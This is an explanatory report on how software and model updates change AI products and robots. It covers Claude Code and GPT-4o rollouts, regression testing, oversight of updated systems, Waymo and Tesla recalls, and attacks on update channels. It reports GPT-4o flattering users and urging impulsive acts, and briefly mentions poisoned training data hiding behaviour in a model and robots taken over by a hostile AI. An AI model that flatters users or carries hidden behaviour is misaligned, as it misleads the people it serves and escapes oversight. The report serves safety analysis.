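|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less capable work |
| Removal of Claude's old reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition, because of a bug |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one test |

Anthropic made the first change to gain speed at the expense of some capability. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, and those who complained preferred better work to faster replies.

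The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made the program delete it again at every later step, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week.

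The third change limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation at first. Customers who called the models directly rather than through these products were unaffected. Someone who compared only the models' weights before and after the changes would have found nothing wrong. A device maker that had pinned the weights could face the same problem after editing its own instructions or settings. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions,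 introduce riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public build.

### A change of manner

Some updates do harm without getting any test question wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of its GPT-4o model that agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

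The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

The GPT‑4o update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and went ahead. The user trial couldn't make up for the missing test, because it mainly measured what people liked, and people tend to like being agreed with. Flip counting wouldn't have helped either, since it needs a right answer for each case. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each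 week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Testing each update before adopting it

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that a developer runs on every new version to check that what used to work still does. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose building one around the failures that would matter most to a particular product. The developer first writes down what the model must do, in measurable terms, then groups the tests by type of risk and gives each group its own pass mark. A failure in any group blocks the update until someone has reviewed it, even if the average score is good. For a programming assistant, they suggest requiring that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured output have the correct format, and that no code break the security rules.

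Chishti and colleagues tested the idea in a small trial. They ran 25 prompts by hand, three to five times each, on seven Claude models through the ordinary website, and set the pass marks by intuition. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from one model to the next, while structured output varied more. One model produced a database function that passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change at Anthropic, but with so few runs the difference could equally have been chance.

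A few successful runs don't establish that a prompt works reliably. A model that fails 45% of the time would still pass five runs in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt works more than 95% of the time, a developer needs about 59 runs without a failure. Testing 25 prompts on seven models this way takes more than 10,000 runs.

Running a test suite more times doesn't help with cases it doesn't contain. Suppose the robot's maker tests updates on 500 photographs chosen at random from the 9,000 that the old version got right. The new version would fail on about 22 of them, enough to show that the update breaks things. The maker could then retrain the model until it passes all 500. But most of the 400 broken cases weren't in the suite, and the retraining may have broken other cases. If a dangerous situation makes up one case in 10,000, a random suite of 500 has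 a 95% chance of missing it.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a fixed test set and a fresh one drawn from changed conditions. They also propose measuring how often the type of outcome changes between versions, for example from asking a person to going ahead alone. This would catch a robot that stopped asking before handling knives, but not one that still asks and now describes the knife as a spoon, because the type of outcome is the same.

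A developer also needs a way to act on a failed test. A hospital that controls when its pumps update can keep the old version while it investigates. The developer of an iPhone app can't hold back Apple's new model. Once a customer has installed the new operating system, the developer can only rewrite the prompt, switch the feature off or supply a different model.

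## What happens to oversight when an update adds a new ability?

A capability upgrade is an update that lets a device do something new, whereas a repair makes it do properly what its assessors already assumed it did. A regression suite tests what the device could already do, so it has no earlier result to compare with the new behaviour. The people who judged the device safe may never have considered that behaviour either.

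Makers often sort updates by which layer of software changes, not by whether the device gains an ability. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey, divides car updates into firmware updates, which are typically safety patches, and application updates, which add features. But new weights for a driving model could both stop a car braking for shadows and let it change lanes by itself. Tesla remotely added automatic lane changes to its cars some time after 2015, according to Axios' *The hidden risks of remote software updates* (2018). The US National Academies warn that a driver-assistance system can change from one drive to the next.

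### What a safety case takes for granted

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence holds only under certain assumptions about what the device can do, where it works and who supervises it. Assumptions about what a device can't do are especially useful because each one lets assessors rule out a group of dangers. For example, if a robot can't climb stairs, assessors don't have to study what it might do on the upper floor.

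Suppose a maker claims that its home robot will not bring anyone anything poisonous or sharp. Households keep medicines, cleaning products and knives in closed bottles, cupboards and drawers, and the robot failed to open any of these in 2,000 trials, so the assessors accept the claim. A year later the maker sends out a model that folds laundry better and can also open containers, because its training included more household video.

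| Assumption | After the update | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can't open containers | False | The maker, if its engineers test for it; the owner, on seeing it happen |
| Dangerous things are out of reach once someone has put them away | False, although nobody has moved them | The owner, on thinking of the medicine cabinet |
| A child-resistant cap keeps tablets from a child | False if the robot opens the bottle when the child asks | Perhaps nobody until a child asks |
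| An adult needs to check only tables and other open surfaces | False | The owner, if the maker explains the change |
| The 2,000 trials describe this robot | False | The assessors, if they learn of the new model |

The danger can grow even if the robot stays just as accurate. Suppose it fetches 20 things a day and picks the wrong one once in 1,000 times, or once every 50 days. Before the update, the wrong thing always came from an open surface and was harmless. If one in ten of its mistakes now involves something dangerous, each home has a dangerous mistake about once every 500 days. A fleet of 100,000 robots would make about 200 such mistakes a day, up from none.

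The robot's fault reports would show nothing unusual, because its software would record opening a bottle as a success. The maker could look for the problem by having each new model attempt everything the robot can't do according to the safety case, and blocking the release if any attempt succeeds. But a failed attempt is weak evidence that the robot lacks an ability, since it might succeed with a different instruction or an easier lid.

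Current standards may not catch this danger either. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot safety lab called Convergent Robotics, argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. One of their examples of a gap is a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, because the robot hits nobody and the injury comes later.

### Supervisors with outdated expectations

People who work with a machine learn from experience when they can rely on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes this knowledge as a function, m: x → {T, F}, which labels each input x by whether the person trusts the AI to handle it (T) or not (F). An update changes the machine but not m, so a supervisor may keep closely watching tasks the device has improved at while failing to monitor what it can newly do.

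People often can't tell that a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to historical portraits, using one of two face-recognition models chosen at random for each of eight searches. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They reported a change 57% of the time when there was one and 62% of the time when there wasn't. The older model returned an average of 378 results per search and the newer one 20, but this difference had no measurable effect on their answers, even though the screen showed the number of results. Most searches used a new portrait, which made comparison harder than it would be for someone who watches a robot do the same chore every day. But the participants knew to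 look for a change, and a robot's owner usually doesn't.

Telling people about an update and showing them the result may not be enough for effective oversight. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes an experiment in which 280 people corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds, the software proposed a new version of the agent. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one, knowing that updates could make the agent worse.

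One group watched both versions on the grid they had just corrected. When the new version was worse overall, this group chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group watched them on the grid where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. A robot's owner who watches a demonstration in a familiar, tidy kitchen could likewise be satisfied with it and choose the wrong version. The more revealing demonstration is also harder to produce for a real robot, because households don't have a single score like the one Solomon and colleagues used to find the most revealing grid.

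Research on drivers suggests the same, though less precisely. Jimin Kim's dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), examined how well drivers understood updated assistance systems. Drivers who had tried a collision warning and intervention system were more confident that they understood it than those who hadn't, but they didn't understand it better. Drivers who had tried a system that helps control the car did understand it better, though they weren't necessarily more confident. Drivers tended to understand a new system better when its features matched their previous system, and to have difficulty when its features contradicted it.

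For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes but needs constant supervision. One software engineer said that after each update "you had to restart each trust again". Another driver had gone through the same intersections about a hundred times and said the car occasionally did something different "out of the blue". Several had no formal instruction and learned from YouTube or other owners. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because further updates would have left participants describing different systems.

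Some drivers quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) test each release on the same stretches of road. If it does badly, they stop using it there, or altogether, until the next update. This is a sensible way to find skills that have got worse, but a familiar road may never require the new ability. The tests also take place on public roads, among people who haven't agreed to take part.

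These interviews are self-reports, mostly from a small group of enthusiasts, and can't establish how often an outdated expectation causes a crash. It is also unclear how far trust in one ability spreads to another. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises the possibility that after a car makes a driving error, a pleasant conversation with it could restore the driver's acceptance before the car's driving has improved.

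### The same fault in every device

People who do the same job make different mistakes at different times, and safety cases often rely on this. Suppose a hospital has 20 delivery robots, each with a 1% chance of being out of action on any day, and its staff can cover for two of them. If the failures are independent, three or more robots fail on the same day about 0.1% of the time, or roughly once in three years. If all the failures come from a fault in their common model, all 20 robots stop together about once every 100 days. The average number of failed robots per day is 0.2 in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference.

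An update can turn the first situation into the second overnight. Mohanty and colleagues write that after Tesla released a test version of Full Self-Driving in September 2023, one driver's car swerved towards the median at high speed, and several other drivers reported similar problems. Such reports don't establish a common cause, but a shared software version makes one more likely.

A fleet's good safety record also stops counting as evidence once an update replaces the model. Ten million hours without an injury are strong evidence about the old version, but the new version starts with no record, and the old hours include no examples of any new ability. A staged rollout rebuilds the record gradually, but only if the first households use the new ability. If the new ability is opening things, and just one in 50 households asks for it on a given day, a three-day trial of 10,000 robots yields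 only 600 robot-days of relevant experience out of 30,000.

### Hardware sold as low-risk

Buyers, insurers and hospitals usually judge a robot by what it does on the day of the sale, but a humanoid robot sold to fold towels has arms, hands and a computer that could do much more with different software. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile AI. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, in robots that move freely and handle objects well. They use scenarios and market forecasts and don't report a case of this happening.

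Vermeer and colleagues' remedy applies to ordinary upgrades too. They borrow computer security's principle of least functionality, that a system should have only the functions it needs. A robot that never has to grip anything shouldn't have hands, and one that does simple chores shouldn't have the processing power to run a very capable model. New software can't add missing hardware, such as arms on a robot vacuum cleaner. For robots with spare capacity, they propose that regulators require makers to justify each added ability.

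An assessor could also judge hardware by the most dangerous thing it could do with any plausible software. An update would then not add a danger the assessor hadn't considered, but the towel-folding robot would face the same scrutiny as one that lifts patients, and many useful products would become more expensive or never reach the market. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and say that few, if any, general restrictions have no economic cost.

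In *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) find a related gap in responsibility. If a new model runs on an old body, it is unclear whether the body's manufacturer is still liable for what the robot does. They propose that robots pass a safety evaluation before release and come with a document stating what the model was trained on and where it is meant to work. They doubt that the laboratories that now test things like materials and locks in consumer products could evaluate such robots. They base their conclusions on laws and earlier research, not on trials of updated robots.

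### The case for a device that can change

The remote access that makes an upgrade risky also makes a correction fast. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 robots and a fault injures someone once in 100,000 robot-days, or about one person a day. If a remote fix reaches every robot within two days, one or two more people are hurt. If technicians have to visit each robot and can fix 1,000 a day, the work takes 100 days and about 50 more people are hurt. Remote access would also let the maker of the container-opening robot switch off that ability the same evening.

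A device that never changes is no safer than it was when assessed, and people keep discovering faults in it. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed a driver who said that phantom braking, where a car brakes for no reason, had become less frequent in newer versions. Perlo and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider when to hold a maker responsible for withholding an update that matters for safety. Alt and colleagues point out that without a connection, shutting down a fleet could require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They add that a permanent connection brings security and privacy risks.

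This is a strong argument for being able to repair and disable devices remotely, but a much weaker one for adding abilities overnight, since a maker can send a repair without a new ability. Some updates do both, though. Teaching a car to recognise fallen motorcyclists adds an ability and fixes a fault, so a rule that delayed every new ability would also delay that fix.

An operator can be allowed to stop a robot without being allowed to change its software. Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots receive software only while at rest and physically connected to an authorised charging station, but keep an encrypted wireless link through which authorised people can steer them away from danger. An operator could then halt a dangerous robot at once, and the robot could get the fix later at its charger. A robot stranded away from its charger would have to wait for the fix. The rule also prevents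 changes in the middle of a task, but not overnight, when most robots would be charging while their owners slept.

### Limits the model can't change

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest limits on speed, range of motion and torque, the turning force of a joint. A separate chip between the model and the motors can enforce these limits. If the model sends a command to move at 2 metres per second and the limit is 0.5, the arm moves at 0.5, whichever model sent the command.

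A moving arm's energy is ½mv², where m is its effective mass and v its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter but doubles the time the movement takes. A robot slow enough to be harmless everywhere may be too slow to be worth buying, and one with a weak grip may drop the person it is helping out of bed.

Such limits wouldn't have helped much with the containers. Opening a cupboard takes little force, and a robot can hand over a bottle of bleach gently. A torque limit low enough to keep every bottle shut might also stop the robot from turning on a tap. Zones around people require sensors and software to detect where the people are. If that software is the same vision model that the update replaced, the zone still depends on the AI. An independent sensor avoids this but adds cost. A care robot also has to enter the zone to do its job.

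Blocking remote updates to a limiter protects it from bad updates, but also prevents the maker from fixing it remotely. If the maker set the limit too high, or a bug made the limiter misread the arm's speed, someone would have to visit every robot. With 100,000 robots and $150 per visit, the repair would cost $15 million and take the same 100 days as before. In the meantime, the maker could instruct the model to move more slowly, but safety would then depend on the model again, which the limiter was supposed to prevent.

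One compromise is a limiter that accepts remote commands to tighten its limits but needs someone at the robot to loosen them. The maker could then lower an excessive limit within hours. But it couldn't fix every bug this way, and someone who stole the maker's keys could tighten the limits until no robot could move. A sudden loss of strength is dangerous when a robot is holding a patient. The simplest limiters, such as a motor too weak to hurt anyone, contain no software and need no updates, but they rule out any future job that needs more strength.

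### Consent, separate releases and logs

A maker could also send out a new ability switched off and let someone at the device turn it on. In 2018 Axios reported that some experts wanted a brief check by a dealer's technician and a mandatory tutorial before a car could use more advanced automated driving. Tesla's release notes and videos explained each change, but drivers didn't have to look at them.

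Local consent would give the robot's owner a reason to think about the medicine cabinet before the robot opens it. But it takes time, and people who see many requests may approve them without reading. The experiment by Solomon and colleagues suggests that the request should demonstrate the most consequential difference, so it should show the robot opening a bottle of tablets rather than a jar of jam. The person who consents may also not be the one at risk. A child, a visitor or a pedestrian has no say, and in a hospital it isn't obvious whether the patient, the nurse or the manager should decide. A maker also can't ask for consent to an ability it doesn't know the model has.

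Owners have a real choice only if they can refuse the new ability and still receive repairs, so the maker has to release the two separately. This takes a lot of work, because five optional abilities, each on or off, produce 32 versions of the robot, and every repair has to work with all of them. The maker could reduce the number by supporting only a few combinations. It could also end support for owners who decline for too long, but then owners who want to keep receiving repairs could only delay the ability.

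Separating the two changes is even harder when both are in the same weights. If an update makes a model better at folding laundry and also able to open bottles, nobody can split the file to install only the first change. The maker can train a second model without the new skill, which costs more and introduces its own negative flips, or put a separate program between the model and the motors to block certain actions. Such a program might block a command labelled "open" but fail to stop a robot from tipping a box over to get at what is inside.

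If something goes wrong, investigators need to know which version was running. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the eight layers described earlier would take 256 bytes. A robot that did 100 tasks a day and saved this record with each one would use about 9 megabytes a year. The cloud model is the difficult entry because the robot can record only the version that the server reports.

Version numbers don't show what the robot saw, so Perlo and colleagues want "black boxes" that keep the sensor data, and if possible the model's reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. Five minutes of video at 1 megabyte per second takes up 300 megabytes. Video from a home may also show people undressed, ill or arguing, and Perlo and colleagues note that the recordings would give data thieves another target. A maker could keep the version record permanently and overwrite the video every few minutes unless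 the robot detects an accident. But if the robot hands a child an open bottle of tablets without detecting anything wrong, the video may be gone by the time a parent finds the bottle.

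## How well have remote fixes worked in self-driving cars?

Driverless taxis have an unusually detailed public record of remote repairs for AI devices, because US law requires their makers to report safety defects to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Waymo issued five software recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. It sometimes restricted its cars within a day of an incident, and could install a finished update on its whole fleet in under two weeks. But similar incidents happened again after two of the repairs, one for school buses and one for freeway construction zones.

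### What a recall means when the remedy is software

In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves a model before it goes on sale. If a maker decides that a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it must report the defect within five working days and repair it free of charge. The repair can be an OTA update, so a recalled car may not need to go to a garage.

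The maker can finish the repair before it reports the defect. In November 2026 Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one car followed an officer's directions and then crashed after something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no other owners to notify. If customers own the cars, the maker must notify them, but their cars may already have the new software when the letter arrives.

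NHTSA checks that each report contains the required information. It doesn't have to test or approve the software first, whereas some updates need official approval under UN rules and in China. When Waymo reported a fault involving flooded roads before it had a permanent repair, NHTSA acknowledged the report with the note "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report.

NHTSA may open an investigation to look more closely, but doing so is not a finding against the maker. A preliminary evaluation examines whether there may be a defect, an engineering analysis studies the possible defect in more depth, and a recall query examines whether an earlier repair was adequate.

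In a 2025 letter about school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version involved in each incident, every relevant change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. The request covered systems "on or off the vehicle", including the staff who advise the cars remotely. Failing to answer promptly and fully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

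### Restricting a car is faster than repairing it

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down but kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, says that the company restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars the same day by changing their maps and weather rules to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing the permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

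Waymo could act so quickly because it didn't have to improve the cars' driving in water. But the restriction protects a car only if the maps and weather data correctly predict where the water will be.

The freeway recall took several attempts. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. In its report, Waymo blames software that either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

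Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall and updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them a higher priority and slow the car down inside them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, presumably with cars that already had the update.

The problem continued after that repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall, but it had no permanent repair.

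| Recall | Fault | Cars | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drives on while a school bus is still stopped with its signals active | 3,067 | Update, 5–17 November 2025 | Violations continued; NHTSA is reviewing the repair |
| May 2026 | Slows for floodwater on fast roads but may not stop | 3,791 | Restrictions on the day of the incident | No permanent repair when Waymo filed |
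| June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Restrictions, then an update on 16–29 June | Eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Permanent repair unfinished |
| November 2026 | Responds wrongly to officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Update finished on 6 November | Too recent to judge |

A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, so a ban on freeway driving is much easier to trust than a new driving model. But passengers lose a service, and some trips move to city streets, where they may endanger more pedestrians.

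Vehicle totals across recalls can be misleading because they include the same cars more than once. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a website's summary of NHTSA data, lists six recalls from 2024 to 2026, not counting November's two. It gives a total of 13,057 affected vehicles, but Waymo's fleet had only 4,488 cars in November.

One of the six involved cars that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo filed the recall in May 2025, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than a release dated 7 November 2024, so the public recall came about six months after the improved version. Bhattacharjee and Shi note that Waymo also installed a new map with the software, at its garage, so that the two would match.

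Other companies repair their fleets the same way. Amazon's Zoox halted its robotaxis in one city in 2025 after an empty vehicle collided with another car, and resumed service after a remote update, according to Bhattacharjee and Shi. In *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*, Campbell (2026) reported another software recall on 17 July 2026, shortly after NHTSA called on the industry to improve how driverless cars respond in emergencies. The recall and the return to service show that Zoox acted, but not that its cars now handle these situations correctly.

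### The school-bus repair

An update caused the fault behind the school-bus recall. Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software could now classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car would then drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was still out. The older feature had not caused this before the update, so testing either part separately could easily have missed the fault.

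The first known case was on 22 September. In October Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule. It tested the correction, began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November. Waymo took 38 days to find the problem and decide on a correction, 6 more to begin installing it and 12 to finish, so instant installation would have shortened the 56-day process by only 12 days.

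NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 2 December, after every car had the new software, Waymo's internal safety board decided to issue the recall. The company knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions related to the fault.

The first complaints left it unclear whether the repair had failed. In a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet, the school district in Austin, Texas, said that five violations had occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. But Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some of those cars may have had the old software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the company did not.

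Later incidents can't be explained this way. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 and mentions another two days later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo declared the repair complete. Violations continued after the update, but neither agency has determined why.

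On 12 January, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The NTSB's account is preliminary, but it suggests a different problem from the one Waymo had repaired, since the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer.

Waymo and NHTSA were also measuring different things. Waymo's recall covered cars that stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved on too early because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's investigation covered any Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause. Waymo could have fixed the fault in its recall completely without ending the violations that worried the schools.

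This makes the repair hard to test. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe replay tests, in which engineers run recorded sensor data through the new software, and shadow mode, in which the software runs on a car without controlling it. Either could show whether the corrected software would still move off at the wrong moment. But neither would reveal the 12 January problem if the engineers assumed that the remote assistant always answers correctly. A full test must include the assistant, the question on the screen and the time available to answer it.

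The repair could have had an effect even if most violations came after it. For example, if Waymo cars committed 10 violations in the 9 weeks before the repair and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% would have come afterwards, but the rate would have fallen from 1.1 a week to 0.5. If the number of cars doubled in the meantime, the rate per car would have fallen even further. A school district without cameras on its buses may miss many violations, so the real number could be higher both before and after the repair.

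According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That could mean a later change worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police may not issue a citation for every violation.

Human drivers often make the same mistake. School Bus Fleet reported that Austin had recorded thousands of such violations in the school year, the vast majority by people. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps in judging the overall risk to children, but not in judging whether the update fixed the fault.

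### Tesla's repairs depend on the driver

Tesla's recalls are harder to assess because a person is supposed to supervise the software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. A remote update added warnings and checks.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query after crashes involving cars that had received the update. The agency noted that owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and that drivers could easily reverse it. Some cars may therefore lack the full repair even after receiving an update like this.

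NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 it opened an evaluation of crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that some had run red lights or driven into the wrong lane. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, even when nobody disputes that a crash happened.

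### Why crash rates can't show whether a repair worked

Waymo often cites its overall safety record. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record helps show whether the service as a whole makes roads safer, but it covers many software versions, so it can't show whether a particular fix worked.

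Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week, receives new software every six weeks and has a serious crash once every 10 million miles. Each version drives 12 million miles, so the company expects 1.2 serious crashes per version. If an update halves the risk, it expects 0.6. The chance of seeing no serious crash at all is

without the improvement: e^(−1.2) ≈ 30%

with the improvement: e^(−0.6) ≈ 55%

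A software version's record of no serious crashes is therefore only weak evidence of an improvement. Combining ten versions gives 120 million miles and more reliable numbers, but those numbers are an average over versions that drive differently. The cars may also have been driving on different roads. When Waymo stops using freeways, its crash rate per mile could rise or fall even if its cars drive exactly as before.

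A company can learn much sooner whether a repair works by counting how often its cars meet the situation the repair is meant to fix. If 3,000 cars each meet one stopped school bus in a week and none commits a violation, the company can rule out a rate above about 1 violation per 1,000 encounters with 95% confidence. This holds only if it checks every encounter and that week's encounters are typical of the rest of the year. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. But Waymo withheld even the total number of violations from the public version of its November 2026 filing, so outsiders can't calculate the rate before or after the repair.

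## How can an update channel be attacked?

Waymo could restrict thousands of cars within a day because they all accept commands from its servers. An outsider who takes over an update channel like this has the same reach. Signatures block forged files, the most direct attack, but other attacks are still possible.

| Where the attacker enters | What the attacker gains | Devices exposed | Main defence |
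|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's build system or keys | Updates or commands that devices accept as genuine | Up to the whole fleet | Offline keys, several signers, separate keys for each device |
| Network or cloud | Control through the maker's own servers | Those connected to the faulty service | Checking who owns each device |
| The device | Full control of one device, including its models | Those within reach, or more if the attack spreads | No shared secrets; checks on stored software |
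| Third-party skills | Whatever the device lets a skill do | Those whose owners install the skill | Review, signing and limited permissions |
| Training data | Hidden behaviour in a signed model | All that receive the model | Control of data sources; tests of the finished model |

Most of the public evidence on robots concerns Unitree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A long list of Unitree flaws therefore doesn't show that competitors' robots are safer.

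### The maker's build system and keys

In 2020 intruders slipped malicious code into the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. The company signed the resulting update, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

An attacker does not need to break into the build server if every device carries the same secret key. In February 2026 NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reported that outsiders could obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates and then alter an update that a robot would still trust. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling. Encryption with a shared key hides a file's contents, but anyone who extracts the key from one robot can encrypt a changed file. A signature avoids this problem because the robot holds only the public key. NVD knew of no public method for inserting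 an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would still have needed to find a way to install one.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports a similar weakness in the settings files of Unitree's G1 humanoid. A central program on the G1 supervises more than 20 others, including those for movement, voice and updates, and restarts any that stop. Two layers of encryption protect its settings. The outer layer used the same key on every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered it in less than 0.02 seconds. The inner layer depends on each robot's hardware and withstood more than 500 attempts to break it.

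Mayoral-Vilches rated the G1's security B+ and called its design probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. But when comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry, Mayoral-Vilches credited it with having no built-in secrets, which contradicts the study's discovery of the shared key.

A remote-access key can give an attacker as much control as a signing key. In March 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, a robot dog that Unitree launched in 2021. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), anyone with a valid key could take complete control of a connected Go1 and use it to enter the owner's network. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reported that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only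 two were still active. Some of the robots belonged to universities such as MIT and Princeton, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*.

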